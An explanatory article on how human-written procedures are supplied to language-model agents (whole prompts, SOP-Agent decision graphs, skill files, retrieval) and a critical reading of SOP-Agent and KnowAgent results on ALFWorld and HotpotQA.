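# Human-written procedures in the prompts of language-model agents: when they help and when the model falls back on its own knowledge

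## What is a written procedure in an agent's prompt?

A standard operating procedure (SOP) is a written set of ordered steps for a recurring kind of task, including what to do if something goes wrong. Organisations write them so that different people do the same job in the same way. In recent years developers have also given them to agents, which are language models that read an observation, choose an action, see the result and choose again. The procedure is text that people have written or edited, and it covers a class of tasks rather than a single one.

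The text of a procedure doesn't force the model to carry out the steps. The model processes them along with the rest of its context, and it has already learned a lot in training about how such tasks usually go.

### The loop and the prompt

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools, runs the ones the model selects and returns the results. The model usually selects a tool by writing a function call, a command that a program can execute. *SOP-Agent* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a study of agents guided by written procedures, distinguishes an action described in ordinary language ("read a book") from the function call that performs it, `read(obj="book")`.

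The prompt is all the text the model receives when it has to choose: the task, the available tools, any instructions, and the record of what has happened so far. The context window is the limit on how much text that can be. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, put the loop formally. At step *t* the agent has the context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each *o* is an observation and each *a* an action, and it picks the next action according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). A written procedure adds text to the context. It leaves the model as it was.

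ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, lets the model write "thoughts" between its actions. A thought joins the context, where the model can use it at the next step, but it doesn't change the outside world or return an observation. An agent can use thoughts to split a goal into parts, note which parts it has finished, or work out where an object is likely to be. Yao and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM-540B model on ALFWorld, a text game of household chores. The agent completed 71% of the games with their best ReAct prompt, against 45% with the best prompt that used actions alone. Without thoughts, it often failed to break the goal down or lost track of the state of the room.

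### An object, a lamp and four lines

The example throughout is the ALFWorld task of looking at an object under a desk lamp. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the game, which describes a room in words and accepts typed commands. To win, the agent must turn on the lamp while holding the object. In one of the paper's sample games, the object is an alarm clock. The player goes to the desk, takes a clock, goes to the side table where the lamp is, and switches it on. This takes only four commands because the player looks in the right places first. A room can have more than fifty places to search.

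Ye and colleagues wrote a long procedure for this kind of task, with a branch for each thing the agent might see. Condensed to four lines, it comes to this:

1. List the places where the object could be, likeliest first, and check them in that order, opening whatever is closed.
2. Take the object you have been asked to look at, not the lamp.
3. Go to the lamp if you have already seen it; otherwise search for it in the same way.
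4. With the object in hand, turn on the lamp.

ALFWorld gives the player no such help. ALFRED, the older dataset behind it, came with step-by-step instructions from crowd workers, such as "turn around and walk over to the microwave". Shridhar and colleagues kept only the goals because they wanted the harder problem. A written procedure restores some of this guidance in a more general form, since the four lines above have to work in any room rather than describe one route through one room.

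### What else steers the agent

The procedure shares its influence with three other things: the task request, worked examples, and the model's internal knowledge.

Internal knowledge, also called prior or parametric knowledge, is what the model learned in training and can act on without being told. It includes facts and habitual ways of doing tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broadly useful but static, hard to inspect and often weak in specialised or fast-changing fields. It helps in a household game, for example, because the model has read enough to know that desk lamps tend to stand on desks, shelves and dressers.

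A prompt can leave nearly everything to the model's own knowledge. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) includes a standard ALFWorld prompt for the task of putting a mug in a desk. The prompt lists the furniture, the goal and the twenty commands currently available to the agent, with space for the history and for reflections on past attempts. It also includes an instruction to reason before each action. It contains no advice on where to look for a mug, so on a first attempt the agent has to rely on the model's own knowledge to choose where to search first.

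Worked examples are records of similar tasks that someone has already solved. A prompt without any is zero-shot, and a prompt with a few is few-shot. Yao and colleagues put two solved games of the same type in each ALFWorld prompt, and those examples may explain much of the agent's success. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes success on ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the examples and the new task, not to the interleaved thoughts. Small changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, were enough to disrupt performance. This is hard to reconcile with the original result, because Yao and colleagues also tested the same solved games with the thoughts removed, and the agent did much worse. Under either account, good examples can help an agent a great deal without any procedure, so a fair test of a procedure has to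 use the same examples with and without it.

A procedure can also cover situations that an example leaves out. A solved game might show only a run in which the clock was on the desk, whereas the procedure also includes what to do when the desk is bare and the drawer is shut.

The four influences often work together. Line 1 of the lamp procedure calls for the most likely places first but doesn't name them, so the agent has to fill in the list from internal knowledge. Internal knowledge and the procedure conflict only when they favour different actions. Reversion means acting on internal knowledge when the two conflict.

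### What a procedure can and cannot add

Most obviously, a written procedure gives the model local facts. A model can't learn from general training which team at a particular telephone company handles a line fault, or whether staff there check for an outage in the area before they start troubleshooting. A customer-service procedure that Ye and colleagues tested covers both points.

A procedure can also fix the order of steps that the model might otherwise improvise. In the same paper's data-cleaning task, the agent converts text to numbers, fills in missing values, removes outliers and then removes duplicates. For search, the useful content may be a strategy, as in line 1 of the lamp procedure, or a warning against a known waste of effort. For example, the paper's procedure for answering questions from Wikipedia includes an instruction to avoid searching for the same entity repeatedly.

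A procedure can also include a stopping condition. Their coding procedure has the agent revise a faulty program until it passes its tests or the retry counter reaches four. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of reusable agent skills, defines a skill as having both a stopping condition and a condition for when it applies. According to the review, these conditions help distinguish a skill from a tool, which performs a single operation, and from a plan, which an agent draws up for one task and then discards.

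A written procedure cannot give a model an ability it lacks. An instruction to pick the branch that fits the observation does not help a model that misreads the observation. Ye and colleagues examined nine failed customer-service runs by hand and found that the right steps were available in all of them. In six runs the model had taken a branch that the observation ruled out, and in the other three it had called a function that did not exist.

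Work on ReAct suggests the same thing, although it concerns worked examples rather than procedures. When Yao and colleagues prompted two smaller PaLM models on a question-answering test, ReAct did worst of four methods, apparently because the models could not learn both reasoning and acting from a handful of examples. After the models were trained further on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct did best of the four.

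### Advice and obligation

Some procedures, like most of the lamp procedure, are advice on how to succeed. The game doesn't score the order in which the agent searches the shelves and drawers, and an agent that finds the lamp first, remembers it and returns with the clock still wins. Departing from advice is a fault only if it makes the result worse, and it may even be an improvement. If an agent follows every line and still loses, the procedure itself may be at fault.

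Other procedures bind the agent even when another route would work. Suppose a phone company requires its agent to confirm a caller's identity before opening the account. An agent that skips the check, finds the outage and gives the right repair time has solved the caller's problem but still failed, because the company wanted the check for its own sake. Ye and colleagues capture this difference with two scores in their customer-service test. Leaf accuracy measures only whether the agent made the final calls on the correct path, while path accuracy also requires the calls along the way to match. The agent that skipped the identity check could pass on leaf accuracy but would fail on path accuracy.

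Readers often can't tell from the wording which kind a procedure is, because both kinds are written as numbered steps and if-clauses. One procedure can also contain both. In the lamp procedure, the search order is advice, but the requirement to hold the object when the light goes on is a rule of the game.

### From expert systems to skill files

People were writing know-how as conditional steps long before language models existed. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the makers of the medical program MYCIN, traces the form back to Babylonian tablets of omens and medical signs, catalogued by about 650 BC. A group at Stanford began MYCIN in the early 1970s to advise physicians on choosing antibiotics, and worked with specialists to turn the specialists' judgment into IF-THEN rules. Rule 27, as it appears in the University of Texas at Austin's *Rule-Based Systems*, is typical: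 if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

MYCIN's designers kept these rules in a knowledge base, separate from the inference engine that chained them together. The engine had no medical knowledge, so it had no basis for setting aside a bad rule and could reach a bad conclusion by following it. A language model already has knowledge of the subject when it interprets a written procedure, and it can set a rule aside because of that knowledge. This causes most of the problems with written procedures.

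Early agent systems avoided some of this by putting the procedure in program code. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) models a software company as a fixed sequence of roles. A product manager writes the requirements, an architect turns them into a design, a project manager assigns the work, an engineer writes the code, and a quality-assurance engineer tests it. Language models play all the roles, but the framework sets their order, so no model can start coding before there is a design.

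Ye and colleagues argue that hard-coding a workflow is worth the cost only for tasks in high demand, such as programming, because procedures differ from company to company and keep changing. In a paper published in January 2025, they proposed writing the procedure in ordinary language instead, in a form they acknowledge is modeled on MYCIN's IF-THEN rules. The procedure is stored as a decision graph, a set of linked steps with a condition on each link.

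The form now in common use, the skill, is even simpler. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced skills in October 2025 as folders of instructions, scripts and other resources that an agent can find and load when it needs them. The central document, called the skill file and usually named SKILL.md, is a procedure that the agent can open during a task. Its author need not be a programmer, and Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* mentions product managers, analysts and domain experts among the people writing skills.

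Anthropic made the format an open standard in December 2025. The developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that within days the standard's homepage listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among the adopters, and OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for its coding agent, Codex. By May 2026, one platform listed by Zhou and colleagues had more than 700,000 skills. Agents also generate skills from records of their own past runs, so not all skills are human-written procedures.

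### Two questions

For any written procedure, we can ask whether it makes the agent succeed more often and whether the agent follows it. The clearest evidence on success comes from a paired comparison, in which the same agent attempts the same tasks with and without the procedure. Compliance is the share of the prescribed steps that the agent carried out, whether or not the task succeeded.

A success rate measures how often an agent completes its task, but not what it does along the way. Ye and colleagues scored their household agent by the games it won, and they had to read the records of individual games to find that it sometimes picked up the lamp instead of the object it was supposed to examine.

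## How does the procedure reach the model during a task?

A harness can supply a procedure in four main ways. It can put the whole text in the prompt, show only the current step, list the procedure by name and let the agent open it, or search a library and insert what it finds. These methods differ in what text the model has when it chooses an action and in the mistakes they allow.

### The whole text in the prompt

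The simplest method is to paste the whole procedure into the prompt. At every step, the model's input contains the task, the tools, the growing record of the run and the full procedure, including branches that no longer apply. Nothing marks the step the agent has reached, so the model has to infer it from the record. Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond IVR*, built a customer-support agent this way. A template turns the procedure into a single system prompt, the standing text at the start of the context. Branches become if-then statements, and the prompt lists the tools for every step.

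A model that can see the whole procedure can plan ahead. An agent with all four lines of the lamp procedure can note where the lamp is while it is still looking for the clock, because it will need the location for line 3. It can also return to an earlier line after a mistake.

The drawback is that the procedure stays at the start of the context while the record of the task gets longer. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes, from practical experience, models that no longer fully followed long instructions after 20 turns. Short reminders just before a decision worked better, but the model ignored them when they appeared on every turn.

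### One step at a time

SOP-Agent, a system by Ye and colleagues, keeps most of the procedure out of the prompt by showing the model one part at a time. The procedure's author writes it as a decision graph in indented pseudocode. Each node is an action the agent could take next, usually with a function attached. Each link has either an IF condition, which must hold before the agent takes that branch, or the label ALWAYS, which needs no check. Links can also lead back to earlier nodes to form loops. For example, the data-cleaning procedure returns to the conversion step if any column still contains text.

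A component called the SOP-Navigator keeps track of the current node. At each step it writes out the conditions and actions of the nodes directly below and adds them to the prompt. It also limits the model to the functions attached to those nodes. The underlying agent, which can be a ReAct agent or a simpler one that acts without writing thoughts, then chooses a function and fills in its arguments.

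The model's function call usually reveals which branch it took, so the model doesn't have to state which condition it found to be true. In the telephone company's procedure, the agent checks for an outage in the customer's area. If there is one, it looks up the repair time; if there isn't, it tests the customer's line. The navigator can identify the outage branch from a call to the repair-time function.

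More than one condition can be true at once, so the model can choose several branches in one reply. The navigator then traverses the graph depth-first, following each chosen branch to its end before starting the next.

### When the function call doesn't identify the branch

This shortcut fails when two options call the same function or when at least two options call no function. SOP-Agent then separates the choice of branch from the action. The navigator gives the model a dummy function for each option, with names such as `explore_subtree_A` and `explore_subtree_B`. These functions only identify branches and have no effect on the environment. After the model chooses, a separate query generates the arguments for each real function on the chosen branches.

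The cost in model queries per traversal step is therefore

- 1, if every option has a different function;
- 1 + *b* otherwise, where *b* is the number of chosen branches that call a function.

Choosing two branches with functions takes three queries, while choosing a single branch without a function takes one. In Ye and colleagues' main description, the model can choose every branch that applies, but the pseudocode in their appendix handles only one choice at a time.

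### The lamp task on the graph

The full ALFWorld procedure starts with a choice among the game's six kinds of task, and the function `pick_and_look` leads to the lamp branch. The run below is an invented example of that branch, with the alarm clock in a closed drawer and the lamp on the desk. The table shortens the options and function calls.

| Observation | Options shown | Function chosen | Next node | Queries |
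|---|---|---|---|---|
| The room has a desk, a drawer and a bed | ALWAYS list the likely places and `go_to` the first | `go_to(desk)` | Check the first place | 1 |
| The desk holds a lamp and a pencil | A: IF the place is closed, `open` it<br>B: IF the object is here, `take` it<br>C: IF the lamp is here but the object isn't, `go_to` the next place<br>D: IF the object isn't here, `go_to` the next place | `explore_subtree_C`, then `go_to(drawer)` | Check the next place | 2 |
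| The drawer is closed | The same four | `explore_subtree_A`, then `open(drawer)` | Look inside | 2 |
| The drawer holds an alarm clock | IF the object is inside, `take` it<br>IF it isn't, `go_to` the next place | `take(clock)` | Find the lamp | 1 |
| The agent is holding the clock | A: IF you have seen the lamp, `go_to` it<br>B: IF you haven't, `go_to` the likeliest place | `explore_subtree_A`, then `go_to(desk)` | Check for the lamp | 2 |
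| The desk holds a lamp | IF the place is closed, `open` it<br>IF the lamp is here, `use` it<br>IF it isn't, `go_to` the next place | `use(lamp)` | End | 1 |

The agent needs nine queries for six actions. Ye and colleagues stopped each ALFWorld run after 50 queries, so the three extra queries leave fewer moves for searching the room. A better-written procedure would have avoided them. Options C and D call the same function and lead to the same four options, so the author could have merged them. The author could have merged the two options that follow `take` for the same reason.

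### What the filter leaves to the model

In the second row, the agent is at the desk and can see the lamp. The filter rules out heating an object or putting one down, because no option at that node has those functions. But `take` is available, and the model fills in its argument. Option B in the original procedure specifies an object "other than the desklamp", but the navigator doesn't enforce that wording, so the model can still call `take(lamp)`. Ye and colleagues found this mistake in their game records.

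The graph then prevents the agent from correcting the mistake. After any `take`, the navigator moves on to the nodes for finding the lamp, and from there the branch contains only `go_to`, `open` and `use`. With only those functions, the agent can't put down the lamp or pick up the clock, so it can no longer win. An agent with the whole procedure in its prompt and all the game's functions could still correct itself.

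*OmegaUse-SOP* (2026) turns a recorded human demonstration into a procedure for operating software. During a task, it retrieves only the information for the current step. After the agent acts, the system compares the screen with the one from the demonstration and prompts the model to decide whether to continue. If the screens don't match, a person can continue, retry or stop the run.

The filter also can't check whether a condition is true. The model has to judge that, and its judgment depends on clear wording. In an early version of the telephone company's procedure, one condition was "if the line is operational", although the preceding function returned a "connection status". Another condition mentioned an interruption, which the model could confuse with the result of the earlier outage check. When Ye and colleagues rewrote the conditions to name the status each one referred to, the share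 of runs that followed the correct path rose from 84% to 98%.

None of the functions in that customer-service test takes an argument, so the model cannot make a mistake like taking the lamp. SOP-Agent's near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence about tasks where the model has to supply the details of each action.

### Is it the text or the tools?

SOP-Agent changes the prompt and the available functions together, so we can't tell from its results how much the prompt text contributed. If it beats an ordinary ReAct agent, the instructions may have guided the model, or the shorter list of functions may have removed some wrong options. To separate these effects, we would need to compare two agents that are shown the same current step, one with all functions available and one with the filtered list. Ye and colleagues did not run this comparison.

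Balaji and colleagues compared their whole-text agent with one that sees a single node at a time. The second agent also has only the current node's tools, and an ordinary program called an orchestrator, rather than the model, evaluates the conditions and picks the next node. Their score is zero for any conversation with a missing, extra or misordered function call, and otherwise measures how many arguments are correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 0.87 with either design when everything worked normally. When a function failed partway through, it averaged 0.51 with the whole text and 0.86 with one node at a time. We can't tell which of the three changes was responsible for the improvement.

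An experiment at Amazon comes closer to isolating the effect of having the full text in the prompt. In *Eluna*, Liu, Sreekar and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that diagnoses faults on warehouse conveyors using a 63-node procedure. They compared two versions with the same model and tools. One had the whole procedure in its prompt. The other started with an outline of the nodes it could reach from the original alert, and fetched each node's full instructions when it began work on that node. With gradual disclosure, the agent got every node of a given type right in more cases, with relative gains of about 9% for observations, 3% for root causes and 12% for actions. So a long procedure in the prompt seems to make the task harder for the model, even with the same tools. The effect was moderate, though, and the agent could still see an outline of later steps, which SOP-Agent's navigator doesn't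 provide.

### Skill files opened on demand

With skill files, the agent itself decides whether to read the procedure. *What are skills*, an introduction to the Agent Skills open standard, divides the process into discovery, activation and execution. At discovery, the agent has only each skill's name and a short description. The sample skill `pdf-processing`, for example, has a one-line description covering text extraction, forms and merging. The agent reads the instructions, which are in the body of the file, at activation.

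In an example from Anthropic, a user asks for help with a PDF form. The context starts with the system prompt, the names and descriptions of all installed skills, and the user's message. If the model judges the PDF skill relevant, it calls a command-line tool to read SKILL.md. That file refers to a second one, `forms.md`, which the model opens only if it has a form to fill in. The skill's folder also contains a script that extracts the form's fields, which the agent can run without loading the script's code or the PDF into the context.

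A lamp skill would work the same way. On the first move the prompt might contain only "how to examine an object under a desk lamp", and the four lines would appear once the model opened the file. From then on, the model would be in much the same position as an agent with the whole procedure in its prompt.

The text may not last for the whole task, however. Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, explains that an opened skill enters the conversation as one message and stays there. But if the conversation becomes too long, the harness replaces it with a summary and reattaches the skills, starting with the most recent. It keeps only the first 5,000 tokens of each skill and 25,000 in total (a token is a word or part of a word). The last steps of a long procedure can therefore disappear partway through a job, and so can an entire skill that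 the agent opened early. When a skill seems to stop working after the first response, the documentation says that the text is usually still in the context and the model is choosing other tools or approaches.

The initial list of skills is also limited in size. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gives it about 2% of the context window, according to *Agent Skills*. If the user has installed too many skills to fit, Codex first shortens their descriptions and may then omit some skills, with a warning to the user. Nothing prompts the model to choose an omitted skill, but the user can still name it directly.

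With on-demand loading, the agent must therefore decide whether to open the procedure, a decision the other methods don't require. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SKILL-USE*, found that preloading the full text helped mainly because agents no longer had to recognise from a short description that a skill was relevant. When they gave agents libraries of up to 30 skills, most selection failures in the larger libraries were runs in which the agent opened no skill, rather than the wrong one.

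Developers can take the decision to load a skill away from the model. In Claude Code, a skill's author can let only the user start it, which Anthropic recommends for actions with side effects, such as releasing software. Developers can also preload a skill into a subagent, a helper agent with its own context. A skill can also remove tools while it is active, which changes the available actions as well as the text, as SOP-Agent does. The `allowed-tools` setting only lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user for permission, and doesn't remove any others.

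### Procedures retrieved from a library

A company with hundreds of procedures can instead have software search them and insert the best match into the prompt. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model bases its answer on documents that a search has found. Standard systems cut documents into short passages and retrieve the ones most similar to the query. This works badly for procedures because a passage might contain step 4 but not the heading that identifies the machine, and because the same symptom can call for different procedures depending on its cause.

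*SiriusHelper* (2026), an assistant for staff who run large data platforms, retrieves procedures whole rather than in pieces. It finds the right one by comparing the user's problem with a short description attached to each procedure, which contains details such as error codes.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SOPRAG*, developed a more elaborate search for industrial procedures. Each procedure has a card with its title and a one-line summary. Three graphs hold further information:

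- The entity graph links equipment, alarm codes and similar terms to the procedures that mention them.
- The causal graph links symptoms to causes and then to procedures.
- The flow graph holds the steps of each procedure in order.

The search starts by comparing the query with the cards and keeping the closest matches. A language model, the router, then sets a weight for each graph. For a question about the standard way to recover an aircraft from an unusual attitude, it gave 0.8 of the weight to the flow graph, because the question asks for steps. The system scores each remaining procedure as

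R(Q, Sᵢ) = λ · Sim(Q, PCᵢ) + (1 − λ) · Σₘ wₘ · Rₘ(Q, PCᵢ).

Here Q is the query, Sᵢ is a procedure and PCᵢ is its card. Sim measures how similar the query is to the card, and λ sets how much that similarity counts. The sum runs over the three graphs, where wₘ is the router's weight for each graph and Rₘ is that graph's score. The entity score depends on matching terms, the causal score on whether a path leads from a matching symptom to the procedure, and the flow score on the step most similar to the query. The system then writes the highest-scoring procedure's flow graph into the prompt as a list of steps.

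Lin and colleagues tested this graph-based search on 1,000 machine-written questions covering four industries. It ranked the right procedure first for 40% of data-centre questions and 64% of airline questions, and in the top five for 64% and 93%. An ordinary text-similarity search ranked it first for 30% and 67%, so the graphs helped a good deal with data-centre questions but not with airline questions.

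GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave the data-centre answers a perfect average score for being clear, concise, precise and set out in steps. But the right procedure came first for only 40% of those questions, so the score can hardly measure whether the steps came from the right procedure. The answers were for human operators, and the researchers only sketch how agents might use the system, for instance by drafting an email when a step requires the operator to notify the team.

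### Choosing between the four

| Method | Procedure text in the context | Flexibility | What the model can still get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the prompt | All of it, throughout | The agent can look ahead, go back or improvise | It can lose its place, or skip or override a step |
| Current step of a graph | The next options only | The agent can take only the routes in the graph | It can misjudge a condition or supply a wrong argument |
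| Skill file on demand | A description, then the full text | The agent also decides whether to use the procedure | It can fail to open the file, or open it and depart from it |
| Retrieval from a library | Whatever the search selects | The library can be very large | It can follow an unsuitable procedure or depart from a suitable one |

Selecting only part of the procedure text saves more space when the procedure is longer. Ye and colleagues wrote customer-service procedures that average about 12 nodes, with two options at each branching point. Showing two options instead of 12 nodes saves little space in a modern context window, though the model no longer has to keep track of its place. Selection saves much more space with a 63-node procedure or a library of hundreds of procedures. No method of selecting procedure text shortens the record of the run, which can be longer than the procedure.

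Flexibility works well when a procedure is only advice. If the procedure is binding, a graph with no route around a required check is safer. However, the graph's author has to anticipate failed actions and changes of mind, because the agent can only follow routes that are in the graph.

Developers can also combine the methods. Liu and colleagues package each decision graph as a skill. When an alert arrives, the harness loads the skill for that type of problem, and the agent then fetches the instructions one node at a time.

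## How much did procedures help in household and search tasks?

Ye and colleagues tested SOP-Agent with OpenAI's GPT-4 on ALFWorld, the household game described earlier, and on HotpotQA, a set of questions that an agent answers by searching Wikipedia. Newer models are far stronger, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The comparisons still matter, because the advertised gain of 66% in the household game falls to less than five percentage points when both agents have worked examples.

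### The two benchmarks

ALFWorld has six types of task. In the simplest, the agent puts an object in a given place. In three others, it must clean, heat or cool the object first. The other two are examining an object under a desk lamp and putting two objects of the same kind in one place.

Researchers usually report results on the 134 tasks of the "unseen" set, which Shridhar and colleagues placed in rooms that don't occur in the training tasks. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes the whole goal, so an agent told to put a heated potato on the countertop gets no credit for only heating it. One task changes the total score by about 0.75 percentage points and the score for its task type by three to six points, because each type has only 17 to 31 tasks.

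*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi et al., 2018) contains 113,000 questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One question asks which of two *SpongeBob SquarePants* episodes aired first, so the agent has to find out about both. The agent has three actions: `search` opens the article on a person or thing, `lookup` returns the next sentence in that article containing a keyword, and `finish` submits an answer. Exact match is the share of answers that match the reference answer, and F1 also gives partial credit for answers that share some words with the reference answer.

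### The procedure without worked examples

Without worked examples, SOP-Agent completed 108 of the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks (80.6%). AutoGPT, an early general-purpose agent that receives a goal and a list of tools and plans the rest itself, completed 65 (48.5%). Ye and colleagues report this difference of 32 percentage points as a 66.2% improvement, which is the 43 extra tasks divided by AutoGPT's 65.

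A gap of 43 tasks is too large to be chance, but several things other than the procedure could explain it. Ye and colleagues took AutoGPT's score from Yang, Yue and He's *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (2023), whose agent ran in a different harness with different prompts. AutoGPT could take up to 35 steps per task, while SOP-Agent could make up to 50 calls to GPT-4, some of which only selected a branch. However, AutoGPT had the advantage of one to three examples of tool use in its prompt, so the label "zero-shot" doesn't quite fit it.

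A proper control would be a ReAct agent running GPT-4 with the same call limit but no worked examples or procedure. Ye and colleagues report no such run. The 32 points therefore combine the effects of the procedure's text, SOP-Agent's filter on functions and the change from one agent to another.

Some of the gain probably comes from the text, because ALFWorld has conventions that a newcomer might not guess. To heat a mug, the agent takes it to the microwave and types a single `heat` command. Yang, Yue and He noticed that Claude and GPT-3.5 had trouble with tasks that required this knowledge. The procedure by Ye and colleagues includes this convention and adds that the agent doesn't have to open, put or close anything first. With the procedure alone, SOP-Agent completed 21 of the 23 heating tasks.

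Lines like that one read as if someone added them after watching an agent fail. If those failures were on the same 134 tasks, the score would be somewhat higher than the same procedure would produce in new rooms.

### The same worked examples on both sides

The other ALFWorld comparison is much closer to a paired one, because both agents used GPT-4, the same worked examples, the same 134 tasks and the same limit of 50 calls. An ordinary ReAct agent completed 113 tasks (84.3%). SOP-Agent, here a ReAct agent with the procedure and the filter added, completed 119 (88.8%).

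Chance alone could easily produce a difference of six tasks. If we treat the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n] = √[(0.843 × 0.157 + 0.888 × 0.112) / 134] ≈ 0.042,

and the observed difference is 0.045, or about one standard error.

Both agents played the same games, so their runs weren't independent. A better test would count the games in which their results differed. Suppose *b* games succeeded only with the procedure and *c* only without it. Then *b* − *c* is 6, and if the procedure made no difference, chance would typically produce a gap of about √(*b* + *c*). Six gains and no losses would be fairly good evidence that the procedure helped, while 20 gains and 14 losses would be very weak evidence. Ye and colleagues report only the totals, so we can't calculate *b* and *c*.

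Their results by task type are as follows.

| Task | ReAct with examples | SOP-Agent with examples | SOP-Agent without examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place an object | 22 of 25 (88.0%) | 24 of 24 (100%) | 23 of 24 (95.8%) |
| Clean and place | 30 of 32 (93.8%) | 28 of 31 (90.3%) | 29 of 31 (93.5%) |
| Heat and place | 16 of 22 (72.7%) | 19 of 23 (82.6%) | 21 of 23 (91.3%) |
| Cool and place | 20 of 21 (95.2%) | 20 of 21 (95.2%) | 17 of 21 (81.0%) |
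| Examine under the lamp | 13 of 17 (76.5%) | 14 of 18 (77.8%) | 10 of 18 (55.6%) |
| Place two objects | 12 of 17 (70.6%) | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 8 of 17 (47.1%) |
| All | 113 of 134 (84.3%) | 119 of 134 (88.8%) | 108 of 134 (80.6%) |

The paper gives only the rates, but the counts can be calculated from them. SOP-Agent's rates fit the official number of tasks of each type, while ReAct's fit slightly different numbers, so the researchers seem to have classified a couple of tasks differently when analyzing ReAct.

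Ye and colleagues write that SOP-Agent with examples did better than ReAct on five of the six task types, but their figures show four improvements, a tie on cooling and a slightly lower rate on cleaning. One of the four improvements, on the desk-lamp tasks, was about one percentage point.

The procedure's effect varied much more across task types when the agent had no examples. SOP-Agent did very well at placing, cleaning and heating, but completed only 10 of the 18 desk-lamp tasks and 8 of the 17 that involved two objects. Worked examples raised both totals to 14. These gains account for ten of the eleven additional tasks that SOP-Agent completed with examples. Ye and colleagues concluded from the game records that GPT-4 sometimes ignored the procedure in these two types of task.

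The procedure also has a mistake on the cooling branch, where the option for retrying a failed attempt has the function `heat` attached instead of `cool`. The filter would have prevented an agent that reached that point from issuing the right command, even if it noticed the error. The mistake can't have mattered often, since SOP-Agent with examples completed 20 of the 21 cooling tasks using the same graph.

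GPT-4 completed 113 tasks with worked examples but no procedure, and 108 with the procedure but no worked examples. This difference could easily be due to chance. A couple of solved games for each type of task helped GPT-4 about as much as a hand-written decision graph covering all six types.

Other methods already did at least as well. In *AdaPlanner* (2023), Sun, Zhuang and colleagues had OpenAI's older GPT-3 model write its own plan as a Python program, with a check after each stage, and revise the plan whenever a check failed. With one worked example per task type, this agent completed 123 of the same 134 tasks, four more than SOP-Agent's best result. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) objects that the agent gets several attempts at a task, which makes comparisons with other agents unfair. Sun and colleagues, however, describe the revisions as continuing the same game from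 the point of failure.

In their experiments, GPT-3.5's success rate fell from 81% to 46% when the examples were in ordinary language instead of code. SOP-Agent's procedure, with its labels, conditions and functions, is somewhere between ordinary language and code.

### Searching Wikipedia

For HotpotQA, Ye and colleagues again compared a ReAct agent with SOP-Agent, using GPT-4 and the same worked examples for both. Their procedure is a loop in which the agent first estimates how likely the current article is to contain the missing fact. If the chance is high, it looks up a keyword in the article; if not, it searches for something else. It then notes what it has found and decides whether it can answer.

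With the procedure, exact match rose from 0.448 to 0.464 and F1 from 0.589 to 0.609. Ye and colleagues call the improvement marginal. They state that both agents answered the same 200 questions, but the exact-match rates would then give 89.6 and 92.8 correct answers, which should be whole numbers. Both rates would fit 125 questions (56 and 58 correct) or 250 (112 and 116 correct). So the procedure probably gained between two and four answers, far too few to distinguish from chance.

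The agent's behaviour changed more clearly than its accuracy. Back-to-back searches for the same entity, which the procedure warns against, fell from 10 to 4. Repeating a `lookup` can be useful, because each repetition returns the next sentence that contains the keyword. SOP-Agent tried fewer keywords than the ReAct agent but read further with each one. It began 57 lookups and continued them 50 times, while the ReAct agent began 80 and continued them 24 times. SOP-Agent's longest chain was ten lookups, compared with five for the ReAct agent.

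Neither change could have improved the answers much. Only ten of the ReAct agent's 572 searches were repeats, and only four chains of lookups were longer than five lookups. The worked examples had already demonstrated how to search and look things up, and the procedure contains no facts about Wikipedia that GPT-4 was likely to lack.

### KnowAgent: rules about which action comes next

In *KnowAgent*, Zhu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler kind of guidance on the same two benchmarks. Their "action knowledge" is a list of actions with rules about which action may follow which. In HotpotQA, for example, a search can lead to another search, a lookup, a retrieval or a final answer, but a lookup can't come first because the agent has no article open yet. Unlike the lamp procedure, these rules define which actions are allowed without giving advice on choosing a good one. To save work,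 the researchers had GPT-4 draft the rules from information supplied by experts, and people then edited the drafts.

The prompt contains the rules in ordinary language, definitions of the actions and some worked examples. At each step, the agent writes out the actions it has taken so far, then picks the next one.

The most relevant result is for Llama-2-13b, a small open model, before extra training. It completed 13 of the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks (9.7%) with ReAct and 51 (38.1%) with action knowledge. This gain is much larger than the one GPT-4 got from SOP-Agent when both methods had worked examples. However, the new prompt also changed the examples and the agent's output format, so the rules may not account for the whole gain.

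Zhu and colleagues then trained the model on its own successful runs and repeated the cycle several times. For HotpotQA, they discarded runs with invalid or misordered actions before training. The trained 13b model reached 58.7% on ALFWorld. Training alone can achieve much of this, since FireAct, which trains a model on runs by GPT-4, brought the same model to 50.4%. With the larger Llama-2-70b, the two methods scored almost the same, at 78.4% and 77.6%. On HotpotQA, their F1 scores differed by no more than about one point for both models.

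Action knowledge reduced the mistakes it was meant to prevent. On HotpotQA with the 13b model, the share of invalid actions fell from 2.1% with ReAct to 0.35% with KnowAgent, and the share of actions in an illogical order fell from 3.5% to 1.2%. Like SOP-Agent's repeated searches, these mistakes were already uncommon.

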